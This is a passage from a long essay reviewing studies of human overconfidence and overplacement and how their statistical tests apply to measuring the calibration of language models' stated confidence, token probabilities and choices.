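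### Results from other experiments

In *True overconfidence*, Merkle and Weber (2011) asked people for their full probability distribution over where they ranked. Average credence can then be tested for each part of the ranking. For instance, if people divide their credence among the four quarters of a population, the average credence in each quarter should be 25%. Merkle and Weber found considerable overplacement in several domains and concluded that a psychological bias was responsible.

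A much larger study, *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010 working paper; published in a journal in 2013 as *Overconfidence and Social Signalling*), gave about 1,000 trainees at a truck-driving school a nonverbal IQ test and a test of practical arithmetic. The trainees guessed which fifth of their group they would finish in and earned $2 for a correct guess. They had known the other people in the group for more than a week.

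Well over 60% of the trainees placed themselves in the top two fifths, but as in Svenson's survey, a rational population could do that. Burks and colleagues used a different test, which follows from the same fact about averages. To earn the $2, a rational trainee should name the fifth they think they are most likely to be in. Trainees who name the middle fifth therefore have a higher average credence in it than in any other fifth, so more of them should belong there than in any other.

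The arithmetic results were very different. Only 18% of the trainees who belonged in the middle fifth placed themselves there, compared with 40% of those in the bottom fifth and 27% of those in the second-lowest. So a trainee who claimed to be in the middle fifth was more than twice as likely to be from the bottom fifth as from the middle one. To check whether chance could explain the results, Burks and colleagues found the rational population that best fitted their data and simulated 100,000 samples from it. About 1 in 200 samples for the IQ test and 1 in 1,000 for arithmetic fitted as badly as the real data.

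Two studies found no general overplacement. Clark and Friesen (2009), in *Overconfidence in Forecasts of Own Performance*, had people predict how they would do on two unfamiliar tasks, paid them for accuracy, and let them learn from feedback and revise their forecasts. Forecasts that were accurate on average, or underconfident, were much more common than overconfident ones. Benoît and colleagues also count Moore and Healy's experiment as a proper test that found no general overplacement. Its participants overrated their rank on easy quizzes and underrated it on hard ones.

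This difference matters for the Carnegie Mellon results because both quizzes were easy, so the results can't show whether the same people would have rated themselves too low on a hard one. Benoît and colleagues think their results point to overconfidence, but they consider it an open question how common and how large overplacement is.

### What a failed test rejects

The tests compare people with an imaginary population that has a correct shared prior, updates by Bayes' rule and reports its beliefs truthfully. A failed test shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Burks and colleagues make this point about their own result. Only a failure of updating, or something close to it, is what people usually mean when they call someone overconfident.

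#### Reasons to overstate

People may not report truthfully even when they are paid to. In the published version of the two quiz experiments, Benoît and colleagues reject only a rational population whose members "care only about money". People may also enjoy betting on themselves, because they like controlling the outcome or want to look capable.

Such a preference wouldn't have cost them much. The people who bet on finishing in the top 30% gave up a 50% chance of $10 for what turned out to be a 33% chance, an average loss of $1.72. Even that applied only if this was the one choice out of six that the experimenters paid out on. In the second experiment, a student who overstated their chance by 30 percentage points lost money only if the computer's number fell within those 30 points, so the expected loss was about 50 cents.

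Students may also have misunderstood the payment rule in the second experiment. Benoît and colleagues offer some evidence that this didn't inflate the answers. In the first experiment, 74% of participants bet on themselves against an even chance. In the second, 73% stated a chance above 50%, and including the 13 students who said exactly 50% would raise the figure to 90.5%. Of the fifteen students who gave an answer above 84%, thirteen made a choice consistent with it in a surprise follow-up bet. But the agreement between the two experiments can't rule out a taste for betting on oneself, which could have affected both.

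The truck drivers provide more direct evidence that people overstate for social reasons. Among those who scored low on a personality scale measuring social dominance, 33% placed themselves in the top fifth on the IQ test, compared with 55% of those who scored high. In both groups, 20% were actually in the top fifth. Burks and colleagues conclude that overconfidence arises mostly when people tell others how good they are. They leave open whether people exaggerate knowingly or have come to believe what they say, and people's credences are too high only if they believe it.

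They also tested the theory that people avoid information to protect a good opinion of themselves. The most confident trainees were more likely to ask how they ranked, although the theory implies that they should have been the least interested.

#### The correct-prior assumption

To have a correct prior, people need to know both that half of a group is in the top half and how often others get the same evidence that they have. Suppose that 1,000 people try a practice puzzle and that everyone in the top half can solve it. They all think that only a fifth of the bottom half can, so they expect 600 people to succeed. Anyone who solves the puzzle concludes that their chance of being in the top half is 500/600, or 83%, and anyone who fails concludes that it is zero. In fact, four-fifths of the bottom half can solve it, so 900 people succeed, and only 500/900, or 56%, of them are in the top half.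 The average credence across all 1,000 people is 75% when it should be 50%, even though everyone applied Bayes' rule correctly to what they believed about the puzzle.

Moore and Healy showed that quizzes that are easier than expected can produce data like this. Benoît and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants how earlier groups had scored. In the first experiment, only half of the participants saw a chart of those scores, and the two halves bet alike. This counts against the idea that participants bet on themselves because they misjudged how well others would do.

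The hit-rate test also assumes that people know how well a quiz measures what they think it measures. Suppose that 40% of a population rationally believe they have an even chance of being in the top 30% for logical ability. They take what they have reason to think is a good test of logic, but the scores turn out to be random. Only 30% of these people will finish in the top 30%, so the group will fail the hit-rate test because they were wrong about the quiz, even if they were right about their logical ability. The share test avoids this problem because it doesn't use the scores.

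Some evidence suggests that better information removes overconfidence. In an experiment by the economist Stephen Cheung, participants who received detailed feedback on a trial task were not overconfident as a group, although some individuals were still too confident and others not confident enough. Clark and Friesen's participants also received feedback and showed little overconfidence. Both results are what one would expect if many of the overconfident people in other studies reasoned well from poor information, though neither proves that they did.

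#### When learning doesn't correct the average

Lemoine's model shows why experience may not quickly remove the effects of a wrong prior. The model is about overestimation, since it concerns how good people think they are, not how they rank. A person's reward depends on effort multiplied by ability, plus luck. People who think they are able try harder. This makes ability count for more in the result, so the result is better evidence of ability, as long as the extra effort doesn't add much luck.

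Suppose two people both have an ability of 10 and start with 10 as their best guess, but aren't sure of it. In the first round, one is lucky and raises her estimate to 12, while the other is unlucky and lowers his to 8, so their average estimate is still 10. In the next round, both get a result that points to 10. She tried hard, so she treats the result as good evidence and moves 60% of the way toward it, to 10.8. He made little effort, so he learns less from his result and moves only 20% of the way, to 8.4. Their average estimate is now 9.6, so they are underconfident on average even though both updated correctly.

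The error reverses if trying harder makes the outcome depend much more on luck. In the model, this requires the variance due to luck to grow faster than the square of effort. The confident person then has good reason to discount a disappointing result, while the discouraged person learns quickly from a good one. With the two weights swapped, the estimates would be 11.6 and 9.2, for an average of 10.4. Either error disappears only in the limit of infinite data.

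Rational credences average out to the truth only if the prior is correct, and in the example it was not. The two people were unsure of their ability when everyone had the same ability, so their prior was more spread out than the population. When abilities do differ, an opposing effect pushes the average estimate up. Able people tend to get good results early, try harder and soon learn how able they are, while less able people get discouraged and are slower to learn that they are below average. In the simplest version of the model, with normal distributions, the two effects cancel exactly after two rounds if the variance of the prior equals the variance of ability in the population. If the prior is too wide or too narrow, one effect outweighs the other.

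Lemoine suggests that something like this may explain a 2020 study by Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks, in which long-haul truckers predicted how many miles they would drive in the coming week. On average they predicted too many, and the error shrank only slowly with experience. Hoffman and Burks estimated that the truckers overstated the role of luck in their weekly mileage and therefore learned too little from past weeks. But the study had no measure of effort. If luck mattered more for the truckers who were trying hardest, those truckers may have been right to learn slowly.

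## What counts as a population and a belief when the subject is a language model

The economists' tests apply to a group of individuals, each with a type, a signal and a credence. When the subjects are drivers, each driver is an individual. For a language model, the individuals could be its answers to thousands of different questions, its repeated answers to one question, or the model and others it competes with, and an evaluator has to choose among these. Benoît and colleagues wrote only about people, so the mapping below is an inference from their definitions.

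| Population | Type | Signal | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many questions, one model | Whether the answer is right | Whatever the prompt and the model's training offer on that question | All three tests, with accuracy as *y* |
| Many samples of one answer | Whether that sample is right | The reasoning written in that sample | None of the three tests, but a rule against predictable drift |
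| Many models | The model's rank in the group | What the model has to go on about its own ability | All three tests, weakened by small numbers |

In most evaluations, one model answers many questions, so *y* is the share of its answers that are right. Every driver can know that half of all drivers are in the top half, because this is true by definition. The share of right answers on a quiz is not fixed in this way, so the evaluator has to count them and the model has to guess how hard the quiz is. The correct-prior assumption is therefore harder for a model to satisfy than for a driver.

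Even so, some data fall far outside the limits. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put 3,000 questions to each of five small Qwen2.5 models and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. The models gave a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. By the share test, a rational population could be this confident only if at least 79% of its answers were right (0.9 × 0.875). Ghosh and colleagues didn't run this test, but on the 842 questions they used to compare measures of confidence, only 28% of the answers were right.

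An evaluator can sample several answers to the same question because a model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then drawing one at random. The three tests do not cover repeated samples of a single answer. If ten samples all name Sydney as the capital of Australia, they share the same error, like the ten tosses in Dorst's urn example. Ten samples on each of 500 questions therefore give an evaluator at most 500 independent data points.

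A different rule does apply to repeated samples, which is that a model's estimate should not change on average when a new sample is added. Suppose a model reads a record of coin tosses and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 60%. It then generates that toss and adds it to the record. If heads would raise its estimate to 62% and tails would lower it to 57%, the average is still 60% (0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 57). If the average were higher, the estimate would be predictably too low before the toss was generated. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes this rule, the martingale property, as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning from data whose order doesn't matter. Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models broke it in simple synthetic experiments.

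Sampling also makes it unclear whether a belief belongs to the model as a whole or only to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A claim that the model is biased may therefore be true of some of its conversations and not others.

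A comparison of many models most closely resembles a survey of drivers, since only half the models can be in the top half. But the studies by Michael, Ansari, Ren and their colleagues each compared only eight to eleven models, and models often share training data. In a group that small, every member can rationally expect to be the best, as Benoît and Dubra showed with their example of two firms.

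### Asking again with one detail changed

If a person states a credence and then places a bet, the first answer can influence the second. Evaluators of models can avoid this problem, which Benoît and colleagues could not. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a model for its credence and its decision in separate conversations, so the model did not see one answer when giving the other.

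An evaluator can also repeat a question with a single detail changed. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, either in the model's own turn or in the user's. They tested all four options for each question, so the same answers appeared in both places. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was in their own turn, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, apply the same idea to sycophancy by changing only whose opinion the prompt reports.

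The question and the answer stay the same, so the comparison doesn't require an estimate of how much confidence the answer deserved. It does require the changed detail to be irrelevant, which is debatable here. When these models chose their own answers, they got 58% to 83% of such questions right, so a model's having given an answer would normally be some evidence for it. Nobody had told the models that in this experiment it was no evidence.

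### Four ways to read a credence

The tests take credences as given, but evaluators have to get them out of a model somehow. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish the first three of these methods:

- **Stated percentage.** The evaluator asks the model how sure it is.
- **Token probability.** The evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, or to "true" when asked whether a claim is true.
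- **Frequency over samples.** The evaluator asks the same question many times. If 95 out of 100 samples say that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the evaluator infers a credence of about 95%.
- **Choices.** The evaluator offers the model a bet or decision that is worth taking only above a certain credence.

A model's stated percentages can conflict with its choices. Ghosh and colleagues also let their models answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. Answering gains points on average whenever the model's credence in its answer is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence. The stated percentages also barely correlated with verbal labels such as "fairly confident" (0.13, where 1 would mean the same ranking).

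Token probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and kept them fixed while changing the text that came before them. The average probability of these answers was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced them. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set when measured after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 when measured after the original prompt.

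A token probability also differs from a credence because it applies to particular words rather than to a claim. A model might split its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" without any doubt about Australia's capital. *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes using the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a claim is true as its credence in that claim. This deals with different wordings of the answer, but not of the question.

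Frequencies depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, the first answer will appear in about 84% of samples at a temperature of 0.5 and in about 60% at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and excluding no tokens from sampling, but they add that nobody has explained why even these frequencies should match the model's credences. Frequencies can still be useful. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, agreement among ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as the verbal labels did.

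Neither a chosen answer nor a tally of chosen answers is a credence. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer and always gives their best guess will give that answer 100 times out of 100. With four options, a credence of 26% can be enough to make an answer the best guess. A judge model that picks one essay over another in every sample may assign a probability only slightly above 50% to that essay being better. Its verdict doesn't show how sure it is, just as a driver's claim to be above the median doesn't show how sure the driver is.

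An evaluator who knows what a model is trying to achieve can narrow down its credence from its choices at several odds. Benoît and colleagues could assume that people wanted ten dollars. Yamin and colleagues think such an assumption is hard to justify for a model, so they devised tests that don't need one. Suppose a model puts the chance of heart disease at 30% for each of 100 patients, but diagnoses only some of them. If those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions used information that the 30% left out. Yamin and colleagues found some such information in all sixteen combinations of model and medical task. For GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, adding the decision to the stated credence made predictions of the diagnosis about 5% more accurate on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model.

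### Commitments or inner states

Evaluators disagree about what these numbers represent. Atwell and colleagues treat elicited probabilities as "behavioral commitments" and make no claim about the internal states behind them. If a model gives a claim a probability of 70% and then 95% with no new evidence, its outputs are inconsistent regardless of what produced them. This view suits people who rely on the outputs, but to call a statement deceptive, an evaluator also needs to know what the speaker believes, which is why MASK elicits beliefs separately.

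Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models are usually making a literal claim about an inner state. They think such states plausibly exist but find the evidence inconclusive. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) have since found a signal in Gemma 3 27B that fits this description. It is related to confidence and forms just after the answer, before the model has to state its confidence. When the researchers replaced this signal with one from a question where the model had been unsure, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were the same. The signal also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone.

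That shows where the stated number comes from, but the number could still poorly summarize what the model has computed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that probes, simple programs trained to read a model's internal activity, recovered more accurate beliefs about hidden information in games than the models stated. However, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that probes can fail to distinguish what a model believes from what is correct.

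Smolin and Wilder take a position between the two views. They hold that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing one to it predicts what it does. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas, including kidney disease and the party game Werewolf, with sixteen different prompts per case. For each case, they inferred a single number from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated percentage was over 90% as good a predictor as all the other responses together. Weaker models changed their decisions when the researchers described the same choice as a bet. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all these results and still deny that models have beliefs.

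On either view, it matters how far the numbers obey probability theory. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they missed by 29 points on average when the researchers used token probabilities and by 12 when they used the probabilities the model stated. The token probabilities usually added up to less than 100%, with an average of about 74%. An evaluator who asked whether a label applied would therefore get a credence 26 points lower, on average, than one who asked whether it did not apply and subtracted the answer from 100%. The average test could find underconfidence with one wording and overconfidence with the other. The size of the inconsistency varies by model, and Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 was almost perfectly consistent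 on such pairs.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a model that accepted bets at its own odds. One model gave a 40% probability that a stock's return would fall in one range and 38.33% that it would fall in another, but 81.67% for the two ranges combined. A bettor could buy a ticket on each range, each paying $1 if the return fell there, for a total of 78.33 cents, sell the model a similar ticket on the combined range for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.3 cents whatever happened. Across fifteen models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked.

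A model's consistency may also depend on whether its earlier answers are in the conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports frequent violations of consistency across separate conversations, while stronger models were mostly consistent within a single one. Asking each question in a new conversation keeps one answer from influencing another, but that influence may be part of what makes the answers consistent.

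### Selection on the outcome

Even perfectly measured credences can mislead if the evaluator chooses the wrong cases. Suppose an agent is rightly 60% sure of its answer to each of 1,000 questions, and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. If an evaluator looks only at the 400 errors, the agent will seem overconfident by 60 points, since its accuracy on them is 0%. It will seem underconfident by 40 points if the evaluator looks only at the 600 correct answers.

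This is selection on the outcome, which means keeping only cases that turned out a certain way. Keeping only the errors makes any agent that is ever wrong look overconfident, because its accuracy on those cases is zero. Less extreme selection has a smaller effect. If the evaluator keeps all 400 errors and only 100 of the successes, accuracy falls to 20% while confidence stays at 60%.

Confidence on errors can still be informative if the evaluator knows what to compare it with. Suppose a calibrated agent is 90% sure on 500 questions and 60% sure on another 500. It will make about 50 errors in the first group and 200 in the second, so its average confidence when wrong should be 66%:

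(50 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.6) ÷ 250 = 0.66

If an agent with these credences averaged 85% confidence on the questions it got wrong, it would have made too many of its errors on the questions it was surest about.

Choosing cases by something the agent could take into account beforehand doesn't cause this problem. For example, an evaluator can safely look only at answers given with at least 90% confidence, as the hit-rate test does. Benoît and colleagues followed the same principle when they sorted students by practice scores instead of final scores. The principle also applies to other accusations of bias. An evaluator who studies only conversations in which the user turned out to be wrong has removed every case where trusting the user would have been right.

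### Four verdicts

People who call a model biased may mean any of four things, and each requires different information. The examples are invented, and in each one only the verdict in that row applies to the model.

| Verdict | What the evaluator must know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | The right answer | In a practice quiz, a model relies on a reference book that is nearly always right and repeats a misprinted date. |
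| Irrational given the evidence | What the evidence supported | A model says that 91 is not a prime number because it ends in 1. (It isn't prime, but 11 and 31 are.) |
| Rational relative to training data that misdescribe deployment | How the training data differ from the cases the model meets in use | A model trusts a company's documents as much as the more reliable ones it trained on, and this time the document is right. |
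| Harmful | What happens to people | A model correctly works out someone's address from public records and gives it to a stalker. |

The example of the company's documents shows how two of these verdicts can differ at first and later agree. If documents in training were right 95% of the time and the company's are right only 70% of the time, a model that can't distinguish them is like the careful reasoner who unknowingly got a harder batch of quiz questions. Over many answers, its confidence will exceed its accuracy by 25 percentage points, and the verdict "inaccurate" will also apply.

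The extra confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found may have a similar origin. If the answers in a model's own turn were usually good during training, high confidence in them was justified, and the experiment broke that connection by filling in wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a different explanation from Leng and colleagues, that the reward models used to score answers in training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. Confidence learned this way would not be rational, because a reward for sounding sure is not evidence about the question.

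Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, suggest that models handle unreliable evidence badly because they train mostly on correct text. When they gave GPT-3.5, an older model, false explanations for school math problems, its accuracy fell from 8% to 2% while its stated confidence rose from 74% to 93%. Training can explain why a model trusts what it reads, but it is a weaker excuse here because the problem contained the information needed to check the explanation. With the company's documents, an evaluator could find out which verdict applies by telling the model that only 70% of them are right. If the model understands this and still answers with 95% confidence, its training data no longer excuse the overconfidence.

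## When confidence above accuracy shows overconfidence

A rational population with a correct prior can't be 88% sure of its answers on average and get only 79% of them right, except by luck. Evidence can make some people more confident and others less, but their average confidence should still match the share of answers they get right. Yet four-fifths of a rational population can place themselves above the median, because a ranking records only which side of the median people think they are on, while a calibration study records how sure they are. A gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence of a mistake than a survey in which most people rate themselves above the median.

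Luck matters little in a large study. If a model is rightly 80% sure of each of 1,000 unrelated answers, its accuracy will be within 2.5 points of 80% about 95% of the time. The assumption of a correct prior is the weak point in inferring overconfidence from confidence above accuracy. The evaluator also has to pick a fair sample of the questions the model knows about.

### Dorst's two conditions

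Dorst asks when the share of right answers is a good guide to how confident someone should have been. Suppose a woman named Bianca says she can read the markings on some ancient coins and tell how each coin is weighted. Nobody else can read them, but old records show how each coin landed when tossed. If about 80% of the tosses she calls with 80% confidence landed as she predicted, that is evidence that she can read the markings, whereas a rate of only 60% is evidence that she can't.

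Testing a person's confidence works in the same way if two conditions hold.

- **Deference.** If the evaluator learned that a person's evidence warranted 80% confidence, on average, in a set of answers, the evaluator should be 80% confident in each of them too.
- **Independence.** Once the evaluator knows that average, learning that some of the answers were right or wrong should not change their confidence in the others.

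Georgie's outdated textbook violates the first condition, because the evaluator knows something about her evidence that she doesn't. The urn of double-headed and double-tailed coins violates the second.

Dorst gives an example of how much the conditions matter. Calvin is 80% confident in each of 50 answers. Before marking them, an evaluator thinks the confidence Calvin's evidence warranted is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60 to 99. The evaluator would call Calvin substantially overconfident if the warranted confidence was below 75%, which has a 37.5% chance. Then 35 of the 50 answers turn out to be right. If both conditions hold, the chance that Calvin is substantially overconfident rises to 78%.

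Now suppose the evaluator also knows that the test was tricky, so that answers deserving 80% confidence were right only 70% of the time, and accuracy was also 10 points lower at every other confidence level. The same 35 right answers now lower the chance that he is substantially overconfident, from 37.5% to 22%.

Deference also assumes that the evaluator and the person being tested should draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Some philosophers think that two reasonable people can have different standards for drawing conclusions, one more cautious than the other. Dorst leaves open whether calibration studies can provide evidence of irrationality if those philosophers are right.

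### Tricky questions

A question is tricky if the evidence people normally rely on points to the wrong answer. Test writers often like such questions, and a test full of them will make a careful person look overconfident.

One of the six question sets that Michael and colleagues gave to eleven models may have had this problem. In HaluEval, the models didn't answer questions themselves. They rated answers that came with the questions, about half of which were deliberately false, and they were overconfident. A model used to reading mostly true answers would have had the wrong prior for this set. (This is an inference, and Michael and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to detect false answers.)

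Some psychologists try to avoid tricky questions by drawing questions at random from a familiar subject. Dorst did this with 200 Americans, who each saw 20 random pairs of cities from the country's 20 most populous and said which city in each pair was larger. They were 79.8% confident on average and right 68.0% of the time. Dorst then separated the questions that people got right more than 75% of the time from the rest.

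| Questions | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% |

The hard-easy effect is confidence that is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Some of this effect would appear even if everyone were rational, because splitting questions by how people did on them partly selects on the outcome. Researchers still often cite the effect as evidence of irrationality.

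Dorst simulated a Bianca who reads every coin perfectly. Her average confidence was 75% in tests where 75% of the tosses went her way, 72.7% in tests where only 60% did, and 77% in tests where 90% did. A test can go badly because many of its coins are nearly fair, in which case Bianca is less confident, or because of bad luck, which she can't foresee.

The people in Dorst's study were further from calibration than this perfect Bianca. Adding random error to her judgments brought the simulation closer to the data, but only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had questions as hard as the real ones, with 51.5% or fewer right answers. Another version, in which the available evidence varied at random and justified sometimes too much confidence and sometimes too little, also fitted the data well and produced such results more easily. Dorst thought of applying that version only after seeing the data,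 and warns readers not to put much weight on it.

### Noise in the reported number

An agent may have the right credence and report it inaccurately. Suppose that an agent gives 600 answers, and that its evidence warrants 60% confidence in 200 of them, 70% in another 200 and 80% in the rest. Each time it reports its confidence, the number comes out 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal chances. An evaluator who sorts the answers by reported confidence would see this:

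| Reported confidence | Number of answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% |
| 80% | 100 | 70% |
| 70% | 200 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 70% |
| 50% | 100 | 60% |

The agent seems overconfident when it reports high confidence and underconfident when it reports low confidence. This is regression to the mean. The highest reports are high partly because of error, so the agent's actual accuracy in those cases is closer to the average.

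The average confidence and accuracy in this example are both still 70%. Noise that is as likely to raise a report as to lower it can't create a gap between confidence and accuracy, either overall or within a group of equally difficult questions. It does shift average confidence near the ends of the scale, because an agent that should be 100% sure can only err downward.

Noise can also inflate confidence if it affects which answer the agent chooses. Suppose a model has no information about which of two options is right, and noise leads it to put one at 60% and the other at 40%. If an evaluator counts the higher one as its answer, the model will always seem 60% confident but be right half the time. Michael and colleagues also counted the option with the highest stated probability as the model's answer, so noise of this kind may account for some of their 9-point gap, though they don't estimate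 how much.

### Difficulty the agent cannot see

Moore and Healy explain the hard-easy effect without assuming noise in the report or selection by the evaluator. In their account, people don't know in advance how hard a quiz will be, and afterward they have only a rough impression of how they did. A sensible person combines that impression with what they expected beforehand.

The model treats a person's score as the average score on the quiz plus that person's own luck or skill. The person's impression is their score plus some error. Before the quiz, they are uncertain about all three parts, and each has a variance, which measures how widely it could range. Call these variances *vS* for the quiz average, *vL* for luck or skill and *vE* for the error. By Bayes' rule, the person's best estimate of their score is:

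estimate = *w* × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − *w*) × (impression)

where *w* = *vE* ÷ (*vS* + *vL* + *vE*)

Suppose that a student expects to get 5 out of 10, and that the variances are 3 for the quiz average, 1 for luck or skill and 1 for the error. Then *w* is 1/5. For her estimate of another student's score, the weight on her earlier expectation is 2/5, because her impression tells her nothing about someone else's luck or skill. (Moore and Healy print this second weight in the formula for one's own score. That appears to be a slip, since a person whose impression had no error would then get their own score wrong.)

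| | Hard quiz | Easy quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Score, for her and for others | 1 | 9 |
| Her estimate of her own score | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Her estimate of another student's score | 2.6 | 7.4 |

The quiz taker makes the best use of her information on both quizzes, but she still misjudges her results. On the hard quiz, she overestimates her own score but thinks she did worse than other people. On the easy quiz, she underestimates her score but thinks she did better than other people.

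Moore and Healy's participants behaved much like this. Before each quiz, they expected to score 5.36. On easy quizzes they scored 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64, and on medium ones they scored 5.92 and thought they had scored 5.93. Their overestimates on the hard quizzes imply that they gave their earlier expectation about 17% weight, compared with 6% on the easy ones. Moore and Healy suggest that people had better information on easy quizzes, since someone who names the capital of the United States knows that the answer is right.

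But the student's errors cancel across the two quizzes, because her estimates and her scores both average 5. Hidden difficulty can therefore explain overconfidence on a hard test, but not across a fair mix of hard and easy ones. This matters for language models because evaluators tend to drop tests that are easy for models. A model whose confidence was calibrated to the original mix of questions would look overconfident on the remaining ones.

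The account also doesn't explain why people are too certain. Moore and Healy found that the ranges of scores to which participants gave about 90% of their credence contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. Dorst argues that such misses are weaker evidence of irrationality than they seem, because rational people will also miss often on hard tests. That argument doesn't explain these results very well, since the participants' ranges were also too narrow on the easy and medium quizzes.

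In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) raise a different objection, that Moore and Healy describe what people learn from doing a task, but some confidence errors appear before the task begins. In their experiment, 410 people solved anagrams at up to three levels of difficulty and could stop after each level or risk their winnings on the next. People were underconfident about the easy level and overconfident about the harder ones. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues think that doubt brings to mind reasons against whatever a person believes, so people underestimate their chances when success is likely and overestimate them when it is unlikely.

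The participants had already watched a one-minute demonstration, however. Someone with only a vague idea of how hard the levels are should also keep their estimates near the middle, so Moore and Healy's reasoning may apply even before the first anagram. (This reply is an inference from their model.)

#### Can a model tell what it doesn't know?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, argue that language models cannot detect some of what makes a question difficult. They generated reasoning questions that were unlikely to be in any training data and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o and o1. The models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. People who answered some of the same questions were right 66% of the time and 70% confident.

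According to Sun and colleagues, a person who sees the name of a Roman emperor may realize that they know little about Roman history, but a model cannot detect what was missing from its training data. If so, the model's confidence on an unfamiliar question could be rational even when it is far too high.

An agent that can't identify its particular gaps can still know that it has some, and lower its confidence on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The five models were also about equally confident despite large differences in accuracy, so the less accurate ones had not adjusted for their lower accuracy. However, the questions were deliberately unlike the training data, so the models' earlier experience may have given them little reason to expect so many errors.

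### Eleven models and a life table

The 9-point gap that Michael and colleagues found between confidence (88%) and accuracy (79%) depended on the question set. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions, which were easy for them. Including more easy sets would have shrunk the gap and might have reversed it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the gap arose partly because they used such hard questions.

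Michael and colleagues designed another of the sets, LifeEval, to separate difficulty from everything else. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the actual probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age.

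| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

This design rules out several reasons a rational agent's confidence could exceed its accuracy. Luck plays no part, because Michael and colleagues compared confidence with a probability instead of with one person's death. The questions aren't tricky, since they systematically vary age, sex and margin. The difficulty is also visible, because each question states the margin and anyone can see that a guess is more likely to be within 20 years than within 1.

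The models might not know the life tables, but that is a weak excuse. Michael and colleagues think the models may have seen the tables in training. Even without the tables, few people would expect a third of deaths to fall within a year of the best guess.

Noise could also explain these results, but it would have to be severe. Suppose a model sometimes reported the correct probability and otherwise picked a number between 0 and 100 at random. For its reports to average 34.2% on the hardest questions, it would have to pick at random about 61% of the time. On the easiest questions, it would have to do so about 27% of the time. That much noise would be a serious fault, but not what people usually mean by overconfidence.

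The averages also hide a large difference between chat models and reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. The six chat models averaged 66.5% confidence, but their guesses had a 52.8% chance of being right. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, averaged 79.8% confidence, and its confidence hardly changed with question difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, adjusted its confidence for nearly all of the variation in difficulty.

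This is good evidence that the chat models are truly overconfident, and evidence that the reasoning models as a group are not. Newer models have superseded all eleven, so LifeEval is now more useful as an example of a good test than as a description of the models people use.

### When the evaluator knows what the evidence supports

Logic can fix the warranted confidence even more firmly than a life table. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) used stories about hidden objects. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Nobody can know from this story whether the pencil is in the blue box. If the story also rules out the red box, the pencil must be in the blue one.

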